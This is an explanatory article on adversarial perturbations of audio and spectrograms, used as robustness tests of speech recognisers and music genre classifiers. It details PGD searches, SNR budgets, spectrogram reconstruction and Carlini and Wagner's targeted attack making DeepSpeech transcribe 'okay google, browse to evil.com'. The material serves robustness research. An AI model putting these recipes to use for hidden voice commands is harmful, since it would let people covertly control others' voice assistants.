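# Adversarial perturbation of audio and spectrograms as a robustness test

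## How sound is perturbed and how the change is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, kept within a stated size and computed to make a trained model fail. In audio, the input might be a spoken sentence, a song or a street recording, and the model might transcribe speech, name a genre or remove noise. Researchers began studying such changes to images around 2013, and within a few years others applied the idea to music and speech. Much of the literature is about security, so researchers often write of attacks and attackers. The same computation can also test robustness, meaning how well a model keeps its correct output under perturbation. The tester sets a limit, searches for the most damaging change within it, and reports what the model did. The result is hard to interpret without knowing where the tester applied the change and how they measured it, and audio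 offers several choices for both.

### From samples to a mel spectrogram

A digital recording is a list of sound pressure measurements, called samples, taken at regular intervals, 16,000 times a second in most speech research. Each sample is stored as a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767, the range that fits in 16 bits. Most software then divides by 32,768 so that every sample lies between −1 and 1. Papers use both scales and don't always label them. *WaveGuard* (2021), for instance, lists limits of 100, 400 and 500 on the change to any one sample, which are about 0.003, 0.012 and 0.015 on the ±1 scale.

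Some models take this list of samples, the waveform, as it is. Many others first turn it into a spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy by time and frequency. The usual route is the short-time Fourier transform. The software cuts the waveform into short frames, typically 25 milliseconds long (400 samples) with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, so that neighbours overlap. It fades each frame out at both ends by multiplying it with a window w, and then measures how much of each frequency the frame contains:

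X(m, k) = Σₙ w(n) · x(n + mH) · e^(−2πikn/L)

Here m indexes the frames, k indexes the frequencies, L is the frame length, and H is the gap between frame starts. Each X(m, k) is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of frequency k in frame m, and its phase gives the wave's position in its cycle. A spectrogram keeps the squared magnitudes and discards the phase.

A 400-sample frame yields 201 frequencies, 40 Hz apart, which is finer than most models need. A mel spectrogram groups them into perhaps 80 bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as hearing does. Each band's value is a weighted sum of the energies inside it. The logarithms of these values are log-mel features, the input to many current speech and sound models. Some older recognisers, including DeepSpeech, compress the bands further into a few coefficients per frame. *Audio Adversarial Examples*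 (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested DeepSpeech, whose front end produces 50 frames a second.

### Where the change goes in

The most direct way to perturb sound is to change the waveform. The result can be played as audio, and the method also works on models that take spectrograms as input. Every step from samples to features is differentiable or nearly so, which lets the tester backpropagate the model's error through the features to the individual samples, as Carlini and Wagner did through the whole of DeepSpeech.

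A tester can also edit the spectrogram. Image methods work on it unchanged because it is a table of values, like an image, but converting the edited table back to sound requires a phase for every cell. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reuses the original recording's phase for ordinary spectrograms and, for mel-frequency ones, estimates it iteratively with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. Neither method reproduces the edited table exactly. Because frames overlap, each sample contributes to several columns, and an arbitrarily edited table is usually not the spectrogram of any sound. Some of the edit is lost when the tester converts the table to audio and computes a new spectrogram, so a model that fails on the edited table may not fail on the audio.

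Log-mel features are one step further from the waveform, and changes to them are measured in log energy rather than amplitude. *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection* (2022) perturbs them by up to 0.1, in 20 steps of 0.01. If the logarithm is natural, adding 0.1 to a cell raises its energy by about 10.5%, or 0.4 dB, however loud or quiet the cell is.

A newer option puts a neural network between the edit and the model. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) changed a mel spectrogram and used HiFi-GAN, a network that turns mel spectrograms into speech, to produce the waveform at every step of the search. They also edited the internal representation of the audio in EnCodec, a neural audio compressor. With either network, every candidate is a real sound. But they note that a small distance in mel space can still be audible because the distance ignores phase, and that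 HiFi-GAN might bring even extreme edits closer to clean speech because it was trained on clean speech.

### Searching inside a budget

Let f be the model, x the clean input, y its correct output and δ the perturbation. An untargeted perturbation succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted one succeeds if f(x + δ) = t, where t is a wrong output the tester chose beforehand. In transcription the untargeted condition is almost too easy to meet, because one misspelt word is enough. Testers therefore report the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. WER can exceed 100%.

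The perturbation budget is the largest change the tester allows. Two simple forms are common:

- Peak bound: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε. No sample may move by more than ε.
- Euclidean bound: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²) ≤ ε. The total energy has a ceiling, but the search may spend it unevenly and pile it up in the moments where it does the most harm.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish two ways of posing the problem. A tester can fix the budget and look for the highest loss (the number that measures how wrong the model's output is), or fix the failure and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes the first route. It belongs to white-box testing, in which the tester has the model itself and can compute gradients through it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant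 to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method for images, and for audio it runs like this:

1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point inside the budget.
2. Run the model on x + δ and compute the loss against the correct output y.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every sample. It gives, for each sample, the direction in which a tiny change makes the output worse.
4. Take a step. Under a peak bound, move every sample by a fixed amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under a Euclidean bound, scale the whole gradient to length α and add it.
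5. Pull δ back inside the budget. Under a peak bound this means clipping each δᵢ to between −ε and ε; under a Euclidean bound it means multiplying δ by min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂).
6. Clip x + δ to between −1 and 1, so that it remains a valid recording.
7. Repeat from step 2, then perhaps start over from other random points and keep the worst result.

In a targeted test, the tester computes the loss against the chosen output t instead of y and changes the input to reduce that loss, so that the model's output moves towards t.

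Repeating the step matters because Carlini and Wagner, using a single large step along the gradient's sign, could make DeepSpeech transcribe speech wrongly but could not make it output a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first and then flattened out. Later speech tests use from 50 steps, in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), to 300. The perturbation can also be applied to time-frequency coefficients instead of samples. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) does this with the same Euclidean projection, and weights each step by a masking model, which predicts where louder sound will hide the change.

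### Decibels and conversions

A fixed ε treats a murmur and a shout alike. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* argues for limiting the perturbation relative to each utterance instead, through the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂) decibels

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Solving the formula for the perturbation's norm gives a Euclidean bound for each clip, ε = ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−SNR/20). The ratio inside the logarithm is also the ratio of the two root-mean-square (RMS) levels, because RMS is ‖x‖₂/√N and both signals have the same number of samples N.

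| SNR | Perturbation RMS as a share of speech RMS | Perturbation RMS when speech RMS is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 100% | 0.05 |
| 10 dB | 32% | 0.016 |
| 20 dB | 10% | 0.005 |
| 30 dB | 3.2% | 0.0016 |
| 35 dB | 1.8% | 0.0009 |
| 40 dB | 1% | 0.0005 |

To guarantee a minimum SNR by limiting the perturbation's peak, the tester sets the limit ε to the speech's RMS times 10^(−SNR/20). *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* prints this formula with ‖x‖₂ in place of the RMS, which makes ε too large by a factor of √N for a clip of N samples, or about 283 for five seconds at 16 kHz. Anyone reusing that version should divide it by √N.

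Converting a peak bound to an SNR requires knowing how loud the clip was and how much of the allowed range the perturbation used, and papers often omit both. If every sample of δ is either +0.005 or −0.005, its RMS is 0.005. On speech with an RMS of 0.05, the ratio is 10 and the SNR is 20 dB. On a louder clip with an RMS of 0.15, the same perturbation has an SNR of 29.5 dB. If the samples of δ were instead spread evenly between the two limits, its RMS would drop to 0.0029 and the SNR on the first clip would rise to about 25 dB.

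Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper with a peak bound of ε = 0.005 and reported an average SNR of 38 dB. A perturbation that sat at the bound throughout would reach 38 dB only on speech with an RMS of about 0.4, far louder than ordinary recordings. Either their perturbations had an RMS of roughly an eighth of the bound (on speech with an RMS of 0.05), or the 38 dB figure is too high. The second possibility would help explain why their peak-bounded test did more damage at a nominal 38 dB than their Euclidean one did at 35 dB.

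Carlini and Wagner use a different measure, the relative peak level:

dB_x(δ) = 20 log₁₀(maxᵢ |δᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(maxᵢ |xᵢ|)

A more negative value means a quieter perturbation. They report a mean of −31 dB, and it is tempting to read this as an SNR of 31 dB with the sign flipped. It isn't one, because speech is spiky: its loudest sample is many times its RMS, while a perturbation tends to be flatter. Take speech with a peak of 0.5 and an RMS of 0.06, and assume that the perturbation's RMS is half its peak. A level of −31 dB puts the perturbation's peak at 0.5 × 10^(−31/20), or 0.0141. Its RMS is then 0.0070, and the SNR is 20 log₁₀(0.06/0.0070), which is only about 19 dB. In general,

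SNR = −dB_x(δ) − C_x + C_δ

where C is the peak-to-RMS ratio of each signal in decibels. In the example C_x is 18.4 dB and C_δ is 6.0 dB, so 12 dB of apparent quietness comes from the choice of measure alone.

None of these numbers measures what people hear. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, added perturbations with one fixed Euclidean limit to spoken commands of different loudness and asked 18 people to tell the perturbed clips from the clean ones. They were right 97.2% of the time on quiet clips and 55.6% on loud ones, where guessing would give 50%. The perturbations had seemed small when measured by relative peak level, which averaged below −40 dB for every actual command. A single figure for a whole clip also doesn't show that the same perturbation is easier to hear during pauses, when there is much less speech to mask it.

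### What a worst-case search adds to random noise

Adversarial testing is useful even for a system that nobody is going to attack, because it can find rare failures that ordinary noise would miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random conditions. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so the system will almost certainly pass them all. An adversarial search looks for the failure directly, and if a strong one finds nothing, that is good evidence that random conditions within the same limit won't cause trouble either. A search that succeeds proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often anyone would run into it.

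Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise has to be about √d times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a classifier's answer, where d is the number of input values. If the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, only the part of a perturbation that points straight at the boundary matters, and a random direction in d dimensions points there with only about 1/√d of its length. One second of audio at 16 kHz has 16,000 values, so the factor is about 126, or 42 dB. The proof depends on the boundary being nearly flat and covers classifiers rather than systems that transcribe speech, so for speech recognition the 42 dB is a rough guide at best.

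The measured gap is large all the same. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, perturbed 918 LibriSpeech utterances (read audiobooks) at matched SNRs and ran them through two recognisers, one built on the speech model WavLM and one on wav2vec 2.0. Both started from a WER of 4%. At 20 dB, Gaussian noise and background babble each added 1 percentage point to the WavLM system's WER, and a second talker added 10. The stronger of two PGD searches added 47. At 30 dB the same search still added 14 points, while the second talker added 1 and the other noises nothing measurable. (The Gaussian figures at 0 and 10 dB are too kind to the model. The noise had a fixed level, which the researchers reduced where it broke the limit and never raised, so both settings show the same 4-point rise.)

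### Why a failed search proves little

The same experiment shows that a search can miss a more damaging perturbation within its SNR limit. At 0 dB, the stronger PGD search raised the WavLM system's WER by 94 points, but playing another person's speech over the recording within the same limit raised it by 100. The choice of loss mattered even more. On wav2vec 2.0 at 20 dB, one of the two searches added 5 points and the other 51, so a tester who had run only the weaker one would have called the model robust.

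Mądry and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure a search has found the worst example. Their evidence for PGD comes from image classifiers. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, and the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient methods won't do much better on such models. This evidence is weaker for models whose gradients are misleading. Some defences, often unintentionally, flatten or scramble the gradient so that PGD fails to find harmful perturbations that still exist. This is called gradient masking.

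*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for weak searches. The tester keeps all of a classifier's layers except the last, samples points well inside the budget and points on its edge, and trains a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. This makes the edge points adversarial examples, so if the original search finds none on the modified model, the search is at fault. The evaluations of eleven of thirteen published image defences failed this test. Earlier work had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

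Carlini and colleagues also list many checks that take less work. A larger perturbation budget should never produce fewer failures, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to chance. Doubling the number of steps should change little, and a search without gradients should not beat one that uses them. A search that passes all these checks still gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a better search may find more failures. A guaranteed lower limit needs a proof, which methods such as randomized smoothing (a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input) can supply.

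### Robustness of the model, persistence of the perturbation

Many papers also call a perturbation "robust" if it still works after playback, recording, compression or some other disturbance. "Persistence" is a better word for this property. In *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), "attack robustness" means that the perturbations keep working after the researchers add random noise to them. The perturbations tolerated a little noise but lost their effect as the noise approached their own size.

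Mistaking a perturbation's failure to persist for a model's robustness can make a fragile model look strong. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) computes perturbations against speech recognisers running at one numerical precision, then runs the recognisers at another. The attacks succeeded almost perfectly at matching precision but degraded at a different one, which the paper counts as adversarial robustness. The result most directly shows that those perturbations did not persist when the precision changed. A search that accounted for all the precisions from the start might find a perturbation that works at each of them, and only that kind of search would test the model.

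Loudness also matters differently for persistence and for robustness testing. To make their perturbations persist, Carlini and Wagner had to make them about 10 dB louder for added noise and about 15 dB louder for MP3 compression, and none survived being played through a loudspeaker. In a robustness test, the tester chooses the loudness. Allowing louder perturbations turns up more failures, but each one is weaker evidence that the model is fragile, since at an SNR of 10 dB a human listener would hear the noise plainly and might mishear the words as well. A model that fails at an SNR of 40 dB is fragile even if MP3 compression would have removed the perturbation.

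## Music genre classifiers and perturbed spectrograms

*Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) describes one of the first adversarial tests of audio models. The test examined whether neural networks that name a song's genre had learned anything about music or had found some other way to produce the expected answers.

GTZAN, the usual dataset for music genre classification, holds 100 excerpts in each of ten genres, and all 100 of its pop excerpts come from four artists. If a tester splits the dataset at random, a network can score well by recognising the artists. When Kereliuk and colleagues removed 70 duplicated or distorted files and kept each artist's songs on one side of the split, their classifier's accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.49. A much simpler classifier, which used 13 standard spectral coefficients and a count of how often the waveform crosses zero,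 did slightly better than that. On their second dataset, the Latin Music Database, which has 3,229 tracks in ten genres, the networks reached 0.63 with the artists kept apart and easily beat the simple classifier. The networks had therefore learned something, but it isn't possible to tell what from the score alone.

The researchers tested a fully connected network, which labels one 46-millisecond frame at a time and averages its outputs over a 30-second excerpt, and a convolutional network, which processes 100 frames (about 2.35 seconds) together. On GTZAN, a random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) assigned the final genre label based on the fully connected network's internal activations.

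### Why an edited spectrogram may match no sound

Both networks take spectrogram magnitudes as input, so the gradient gives a direction for every cell in the table. But the cells depend on one another, because each frame is 1,024 samples long and a new one starts every 512, so neighbouring frames share half their samples. With phases included, each frame's transform contains 1,024 independent numbers, but the frame adds only 512 new samples. The full table therefore holds twice as many numbers as the sound, so an arbitrarily edited table usually matches no sound. Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama (2008), in *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction*, call a table consistent if it is the transform of a real signal, while others call such a table valid.

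An example in AudioLabs' teaching notebook *Signal Reconstruction* takes a short tone with a spike in the middle, sets the spectrogram column containing the spike to zero, and converts the modified spectrogram back to sound. In the spectrogram of that sound, the column is no longer empty, because the frames on either side overlap it in time and their contents have spread into it.

The standard remedy dates from a 1984 paper by Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim, who solved two versions of the problem. If the edited table includes phases, a formula gives the sound whose transform comes closest to it in squared error:

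x*(n) = Σₘ w(n − mH) · vₘ(n − mH) / Σₘ w(n − mH)²

Here vₘ is the short piece of sound from inverting column m alone, and w and H are still the window and the frame spacing. The formula windows each piece a second time, adds the pieces where they overlap, and corrects for the double windowing.

If the table holds only magnitudes, no such formula exists, and the Griffin-Lim algorithm searches for a sound instead. *GLA-Grad++* (2025) describes it as two alternating projections. The first replaces the current magnitudes with the target ones and keeps the phases. The second converts the table to sound and computes that sound's spectrogram, so the result is always valid. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* explains that this can recover the missing phases because overlapping frames share some information, so their magnitudes together constrain the phase. But the algorithm can get stuck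 in a poor solution, and it leaves audible distortion on speech.

### The search

Kereliuk and colleagues put this projection inside a gradient search, with the phase of the original recording as the starting point. They found that one round per step was enough. The search runs as follows:

1. Start from the clean magnitudes X and choose a target genre t.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for t and step in the direction that lowers it: V = Xₖ − μ∇L(Xₖ, t), with μ = 0.1. (The published pseudocode has a plus sign here, but the text describes descent.)
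3. Set any negative cell to zero, because a magnitude can't be negative.
4. Attach the original phases, convert the table to a waveform, and compute the spectrogram of that waveform. Call its magnitudes W.
5. Enforce the SNR limit. The largest allowed distance from X is r = ‖X‖ · 10^(−SNR/20). If W is further away than that, pull it back along a straight line: Xₖ₊₁ = X + (W − X) · r/‖W − X‖.
6. Repeat until the network's average probability for t reaches a required confidence, or until 100 steps have passed.

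At the 15 dB limit used in the first experiments, r is about 18% of ‖X‖. The pull-back in step 5 mixes two tables of magnitudes. The result isn't guaranteed to be exactly valid, but it should be close because the phases hardly differ.

### Results with and without a limit

The first experiments used target genres picked at random from all ten, including the correct one, so the network would still be right a tenth of the time even if every search reached its target. The experiments in the last two rows of the table used only incorrect genres as targets.

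| System and dataset | SNR limit | Required confidence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected with random forest, GTZAN | 15 dB | 0.9 | 0.49 | chance | 23.0 dB |
| Convolutional, Latin Music Database | 15 dB | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 15.8 dB |
| Convolutional, Latin Music Database | none | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 11.2 dB |
| Fully connected, Latin Music Database | none | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
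| Convolutional, Latin Music Database | none | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |

The GTZAN system's accuracy fell to chance even though the search used only the network's gradients and no information about the random forest. The perturbations against this system also stayed well inside the limit on average. Those against the convolutional network averaged 15.8 dB, close to the limit, so the limit probably constrained many of them. Removing the limit and accepting a lower confidence reduced accuracy further but made the perturbations louder.

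The last two rows show the largest difference between the networks. A perturbation with 1.3% of the music's norm was typically enough to make the fully connected network wrong. The convolutional network took about 33% (an SNR of 9.6 dB), some 26 times as much, and Kereliuk and colleagues conclude that it is the more robust of the two. Its remaining accuracy of 0.21 is weaker evidence of this. With no limit on the perturbation, a search could in principle turn a song into a different song, so some answers stayed correct only because the search ran out of steps. A better search might also have found perturbations quieter than 9.6 dB. The loudest perturbation in this experiment was about as loud as the music itself (an SNR of 0.11 dB), and a changed answer at that level is hardly a mistake.

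To hear what the changes sounded like, the researchers took ten recordings with horses or mules in their history or titles, from Rossini's "William Tell Overture" to the Rolling Stones' "Wild Horses", and tried to move each one into all ten genres on the fully connected GTZAN system. All but one of the attempts succeeded. The mean SNR was 34.5 dB when they required a confidence of 0.5 and 26.8 dB when they required 0.9, so higher confidence took louder perturbations. Unlike the changes reported for images, these were perceptible, but the researchers found them very minor, with the pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments all unchanged. They relied on their own listening rather than a formal test, and their findings are little evidence of how the much louder perturbations that the convolutional network needed would sound.

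Newer genre classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbation. In *MAIA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran PGD for up to ten steps against a recent network on GTZAN and cut its accuracy from 0.828 to 0.551. Listeners rated the perturbed clips 3.2 out of 5, where 5 means no perceivable difference. The paper doesn't report an SNR, so its results can't be compared directly with those from 2015. It also reports a success rate of 84.6% for the same attack, which is hard to reconcile with the network still classifying more than half the clips correctly.

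### Training on single-step perturbations

Kereliuk and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed examples computed against it during training. Their full search was too slow to repeat over 50 to 200 passes through the data, so they used one gradient step towards a random genre.

Accuracy on clean music dropped from 0.63 to 0.55 for the fully connected network and to 0.56 for the convolutional one, while robustness barely improved. Against a new search without a limit, the fully connected network's accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.06, and the convolutional network's stayed at 0.21. Perturbation size is the better measure when the search has no limit, and it also barely changed. The mean SNR went from 37.8 to 36.5 dB for the fully connected network and from 9.6 to 9.7 dB for the convolutional one.

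Their explanation is that the input space has so many dimensions, and adversarial examples fill it so densely, that training on a few doesn't protect a network from the rest. The single step used in training may also have been too weak. It often confused the networks but seldom caused confident errors, while the test attack could take many steps. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, trained music emotion models on perturbations from up to 50 steps, and those models did become clearly more robust.

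### What the networks had learned

Bob Sturm, one of the three researchers, uses the term "horse", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its owner's involuntary cues, for a system that appears to solve a problem but is doing something else. Kereliuk and colleagues argue that their genre classifiers behave this way. The perturbed clips hardly differed from the originals at low and middle frequencies but differed more at high frequencies, which suggests that faint high-frequency energy strongly influenced the networks' classifications.

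The experiments show that such energy can determine the predicted genre, but not that it usually does. The drop from 0.81 to 0.49 on the cleaned-up GTZAN split, which involved no adversarial perturbation, is more direct evidence of a shortcut.

If reliance on irrelevant details makes a network fragile, a network that has to use musical qualities should be harder to fool. Hoedt and colleagues tested this with a model that first predicts seven qualities rated by musicians, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then computes the emotion of a piece from those seven predictions alone. Under perturbations at roughly 32 to 37 dB, its error grew far less than that of ordinary networks and about as little as that of adversarially trained ones. A network with the same seven-number bottleneck but no musicians' ratings was about as fragile as the ordinary one, so the robustness did not come from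 the network's layout. The ratings may not explain all of the improvement, though, because they came with 5,000 music clips, while the other networks trained on a dataset of only 360.

### From a spectrogram network to a waveform network

A perturbation computed on one model sometimes also fools another, which researchers call transfer. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich and colleagues tested for transfer from a network trained on GTZAN spectrograms to one trained on GTZAN waveforms. They perturbed spectrograms to fool the first network, using either a single step along the gradient's sign or repeated smaller steps. They then converted the perturbed spectrograms to audio and gave the audio to the second network.

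| Network and input | Clean | Single step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram network, mel spectrograms | 81.87% | 19.32% | 12.09% |
| Spectrogram network, ordinary spectrograms | 75.84% | 17.35% | 11.58% |
| Waveform network, audio rebuilt from ordinary spectrograms | 78.29% | 27.91% | 33.35% |

The paper's two headline results, a fall from 81.87% to 12.09% for the spectrogram network and from 78.29% to 27.91% for the waveform network, come from different spectrograms and different searches. Koerich and colleagues never tested audio rebuilt from mel spectrograms, because Griffin-Lim made even the clean versions noisy, with an SNR of 8.7 dB against the original recordings. With ordinary spectrograms and the original phase, the rebuilt clean audio had an SNR above 90 dB, and the waveform network classified it as well as before, so rebuilding alone didn't cause the errors.

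The fair comparison between the two networks uses ordinary spectrograms and the single-step search. The spectrogram network lost 58 percentage points and the waveform network lost 50. Most of the loss therefore carried over to the waveform network, even though it has a different design and takes a different kind of input, and the search never used its gradients.

Plain noise may have caused some of that damage. The rebuilt perturbations had a mean SNR of 14.6 dB for the single step and 20.2 dB for the repeated steps. Four listeners noticed a difference in every pair of clips, and most described a "small background noise" that didn't affect their sense of the genre. The paper reports no test with random noise at the same level, but *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) provides a rough substitute. White noise at 20 dB fooled its five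 sound classifiers 21% of the time on average. At about the same SNR, the waveform network in the music experiment lost 45 points, so noise is a plausible part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

Loudness also complicates the comparison between the two searches. Repeated steps hurt the spectrogram network more and the waveform network less. The weaker transfer may mean that the search fitted its perturbations too closely to the spectrogram network, but those perturbations were also 5.6 dB quieter, with about half the amplitude, which could explain it alone.

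Much quieter perturbations hardly transfer. Subramanian and colleagues computed perturbations against four log-mel networks at average SNRs between 49 and 56 dB. These fooled the networks they were computed against almost every time, but fooled a waveform network in at most 0.2% of cases. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports that imperceptible perturbations generally failed to transfer between speech denoisers, even between three versions of the same denoiser. Transfer also depends on the kind of spectrogram. In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), perturbations transferred better between networks trained on wavelet spectrograms than between networks trained on mel-frequency coefficients. Edits to representations other than spectrograms can also survive conversion back to audio. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*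 (2026), Liao, Zhang and colleagues edited a speech model's internal features, turned them back into audio with a neural network, and found that the result also misled speech recognisers they hadn't used in the search.

A tester who only needs playable audio can avoid the projection by perturbing the waveform directly. Prinz and Flexer (2020) did this to an instrument classifier in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*. They also compared their attacks with random noise, which the genre experiments did not do. Their four attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 0.835 to 0.25 or lower, while white noise at 42 dB, about as quiet as their targeted perturbations, left it at 0.79.

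## DeepSpeech and the smallest waveform change that yields a chosen transcript

Unlike a genre classifier with ten possible answers, a speech recogniser can output any sentence. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest waveform change that would make DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser, output a sentence they chose. In one of their examples, a speaker says "without the dataset the article is useless" and DeepSpeech transcribes "okay google, browse to evil.com". Houdini, the best earlier method, could only produce phrases that sounded like the original, and its developers had concluded that speech recognisers were much harder to target than image classifiers.

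### Why a transcript is harder to target than a label

An image or genre classifier outputs a score for every class, so a tester can pick a wrong class and raise its score. DeepSpeech scores characters rather than whole sentences. It divides the recording into 50 frames a second and, for each frame, outputs a probability for every letter, the space and a "blank" that stands for no character. A decoder turns the frames into text by merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks. Merging lets a sound last several frames, and a blank between the two l's keeps "hello" from becoming "helo".

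An alignment of a text is a frame-by-frame sequence that reduces to that text. The word "no" has five alignments in three frames: nno, noo, –no, n–o and no–, where "–" is the blank. By the formula in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017), a 50-character phrase without double letters has about 2 × 10⁴⁰ alignments in 100 frames (two seconds of audio). A tester who wants DeepSpeech to output that phrase doesn't know in advance which letter should go in which frame.

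People who train recognisers have the same problem, because their data consists of recordings and texts with no timing. Their usual solution is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds up the probabilities of all the alignments:

Pr(t | x) = Σ_π Πᵢ yᵢ(πᵢ)

CTC-Loss(x, t) = −log Pr(t | x)

Here t is the target text, π runs over its alignments, and yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives in frame i to the character that π puts there. The algorithm merges alignments that have produced the same part of the text by the same frame and carries forward a single total for them, so it can compute the sum quickly without listing every alignment. The loss is also differentiable, so a tester can compute its gradient with respect to the audio samples. In Carlini and Wagner's 2018 talk on the work, CTC loss is the only change they call necessary to make the image method work on speech.

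Finding the most probable text is harder than scoring a given one, and decoders do it only approximately. Greedy decoding takes the most likely character in each frame. Suppose the blank has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has 0.4 in each of two frames. The most likely alignment is two blanks, at 0.36, so a greedy decoder outputs nothing. But the other three alignments all reduce to "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.64. Beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once and sums the probabilities of each text's alignments, would normally find the "a". The choice of decoder affects one of the main results below.

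### Lowering the limit after each success

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest perturbation that produces the chosen output, rather than testing with a fixed limit on perturbation size. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, describes this as the more complex problem because the search must both find a perturbation that works and minimize its size.

Gradient descent can't directly enforce the condition that the transcript must equal t, so CTC loss takes its place. Minimising the peak directly doesn't work well either, because the peak depends on only the loudest sample, and the search tends to oscillate without settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore minimised the energy of the perturbation and put a ceiling τ on its relative peak level:

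minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-Loss(x + δ, t), subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

The constant c sets how much the transcript matters compared with quietness. The search runs like this:

1. Start with τ high enough for a solution to be easy to find.
2. Adjust all the samples together with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that adapts its step size for each sample.
3. When DeepSpeech outputs exactly t, keep that perturbation, lower τ and continue.
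4. Stop when the search finds no solution under the current ceiling, or after 5,000 steps. The last perturbation that worked is the answer.

They also added random noise during the search, because rounding the samples to 16-bit whole numbers could otherwise undo the result. One search took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when they ran ten together.

This method only ever lowers the limit on the perturbation's size. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes a later method for images that also raises the limit when a perturbation stops working, so the search crosses back and forth over the boundary between right and wrong answers in shrinking steps. Pintor and colleagues point out that a minimum-size search lets the tester work out a model's accuracy at any budget without running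 the search again, by counting the inputs whose smallest successful perturbation falls under that budget.

One model may hold up better against small perturbations and another against large ones, so a comparison between them can depend on the perturbation size. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that 17 defended image classifiers moved by at least five places in a ranking when the limit on the perturbation's Euclidean size changed. The smallest perturbation that a search finds gives only an upper limit on the true minimum size.

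### A thousand source and target pairs

Carlini and Wagner used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings. For each clip they picked ten incorrect transcripts at random, leaving out any that were too long for the clip's number of frames. They counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly.

All the searches succeeded, at a mean relative peak level of −31 dB. *WaveGuard* reports the same success rate from a separate run on the same clips, but with only four target phrases and one target per clip.

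The 100% success rate is less informative than the average distortion of −31 dB, since a search with no fixed limit on loudness can always make the perturbation louder. The result is striking because the loudest sample of the average perturbation was only about 2.8% as large as the loudest sample of the speech.

The 95% interval for the levels ran from −15 to −45 dB, so the hardest targets needed a peak about 30 times as large, relative to the speech, as the easiest. If the interval leaves out equal shares at both ends, a tester who set the limit at −45 dB would have reached only 2 or 3% of the targets and might have called DeepSpeech robust, while a limit of −15 dB would have let the same tester reach about 97%.

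### Harder goals need louder perturbations

Carlini and Wagner repeated the search with easier and harder goals. The levels below are means, except the one for silence, which is a bound.

| Starting audio and goal | Relative peak level | Perturbation's peak as a share of the clip's |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |
| Speech to a chosen sentence, greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
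| Speech to a chosen sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Classical music to a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Audio to text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |

The −38 dB result comes from a better loss. CTC loss keeps falling as the target becomes more probable, even after the decoder already outputs it. If the target is "ABCD" and the output is "ABCX", the search still spends effort on making the A more like an A. The improved loss looks at each frame separately and drops to zero once the wanted character has the highest score:

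ℓᵢ = max(max_{c≠πᵢ} yᵢ(c) − yᵢ(πᵢ), 0)

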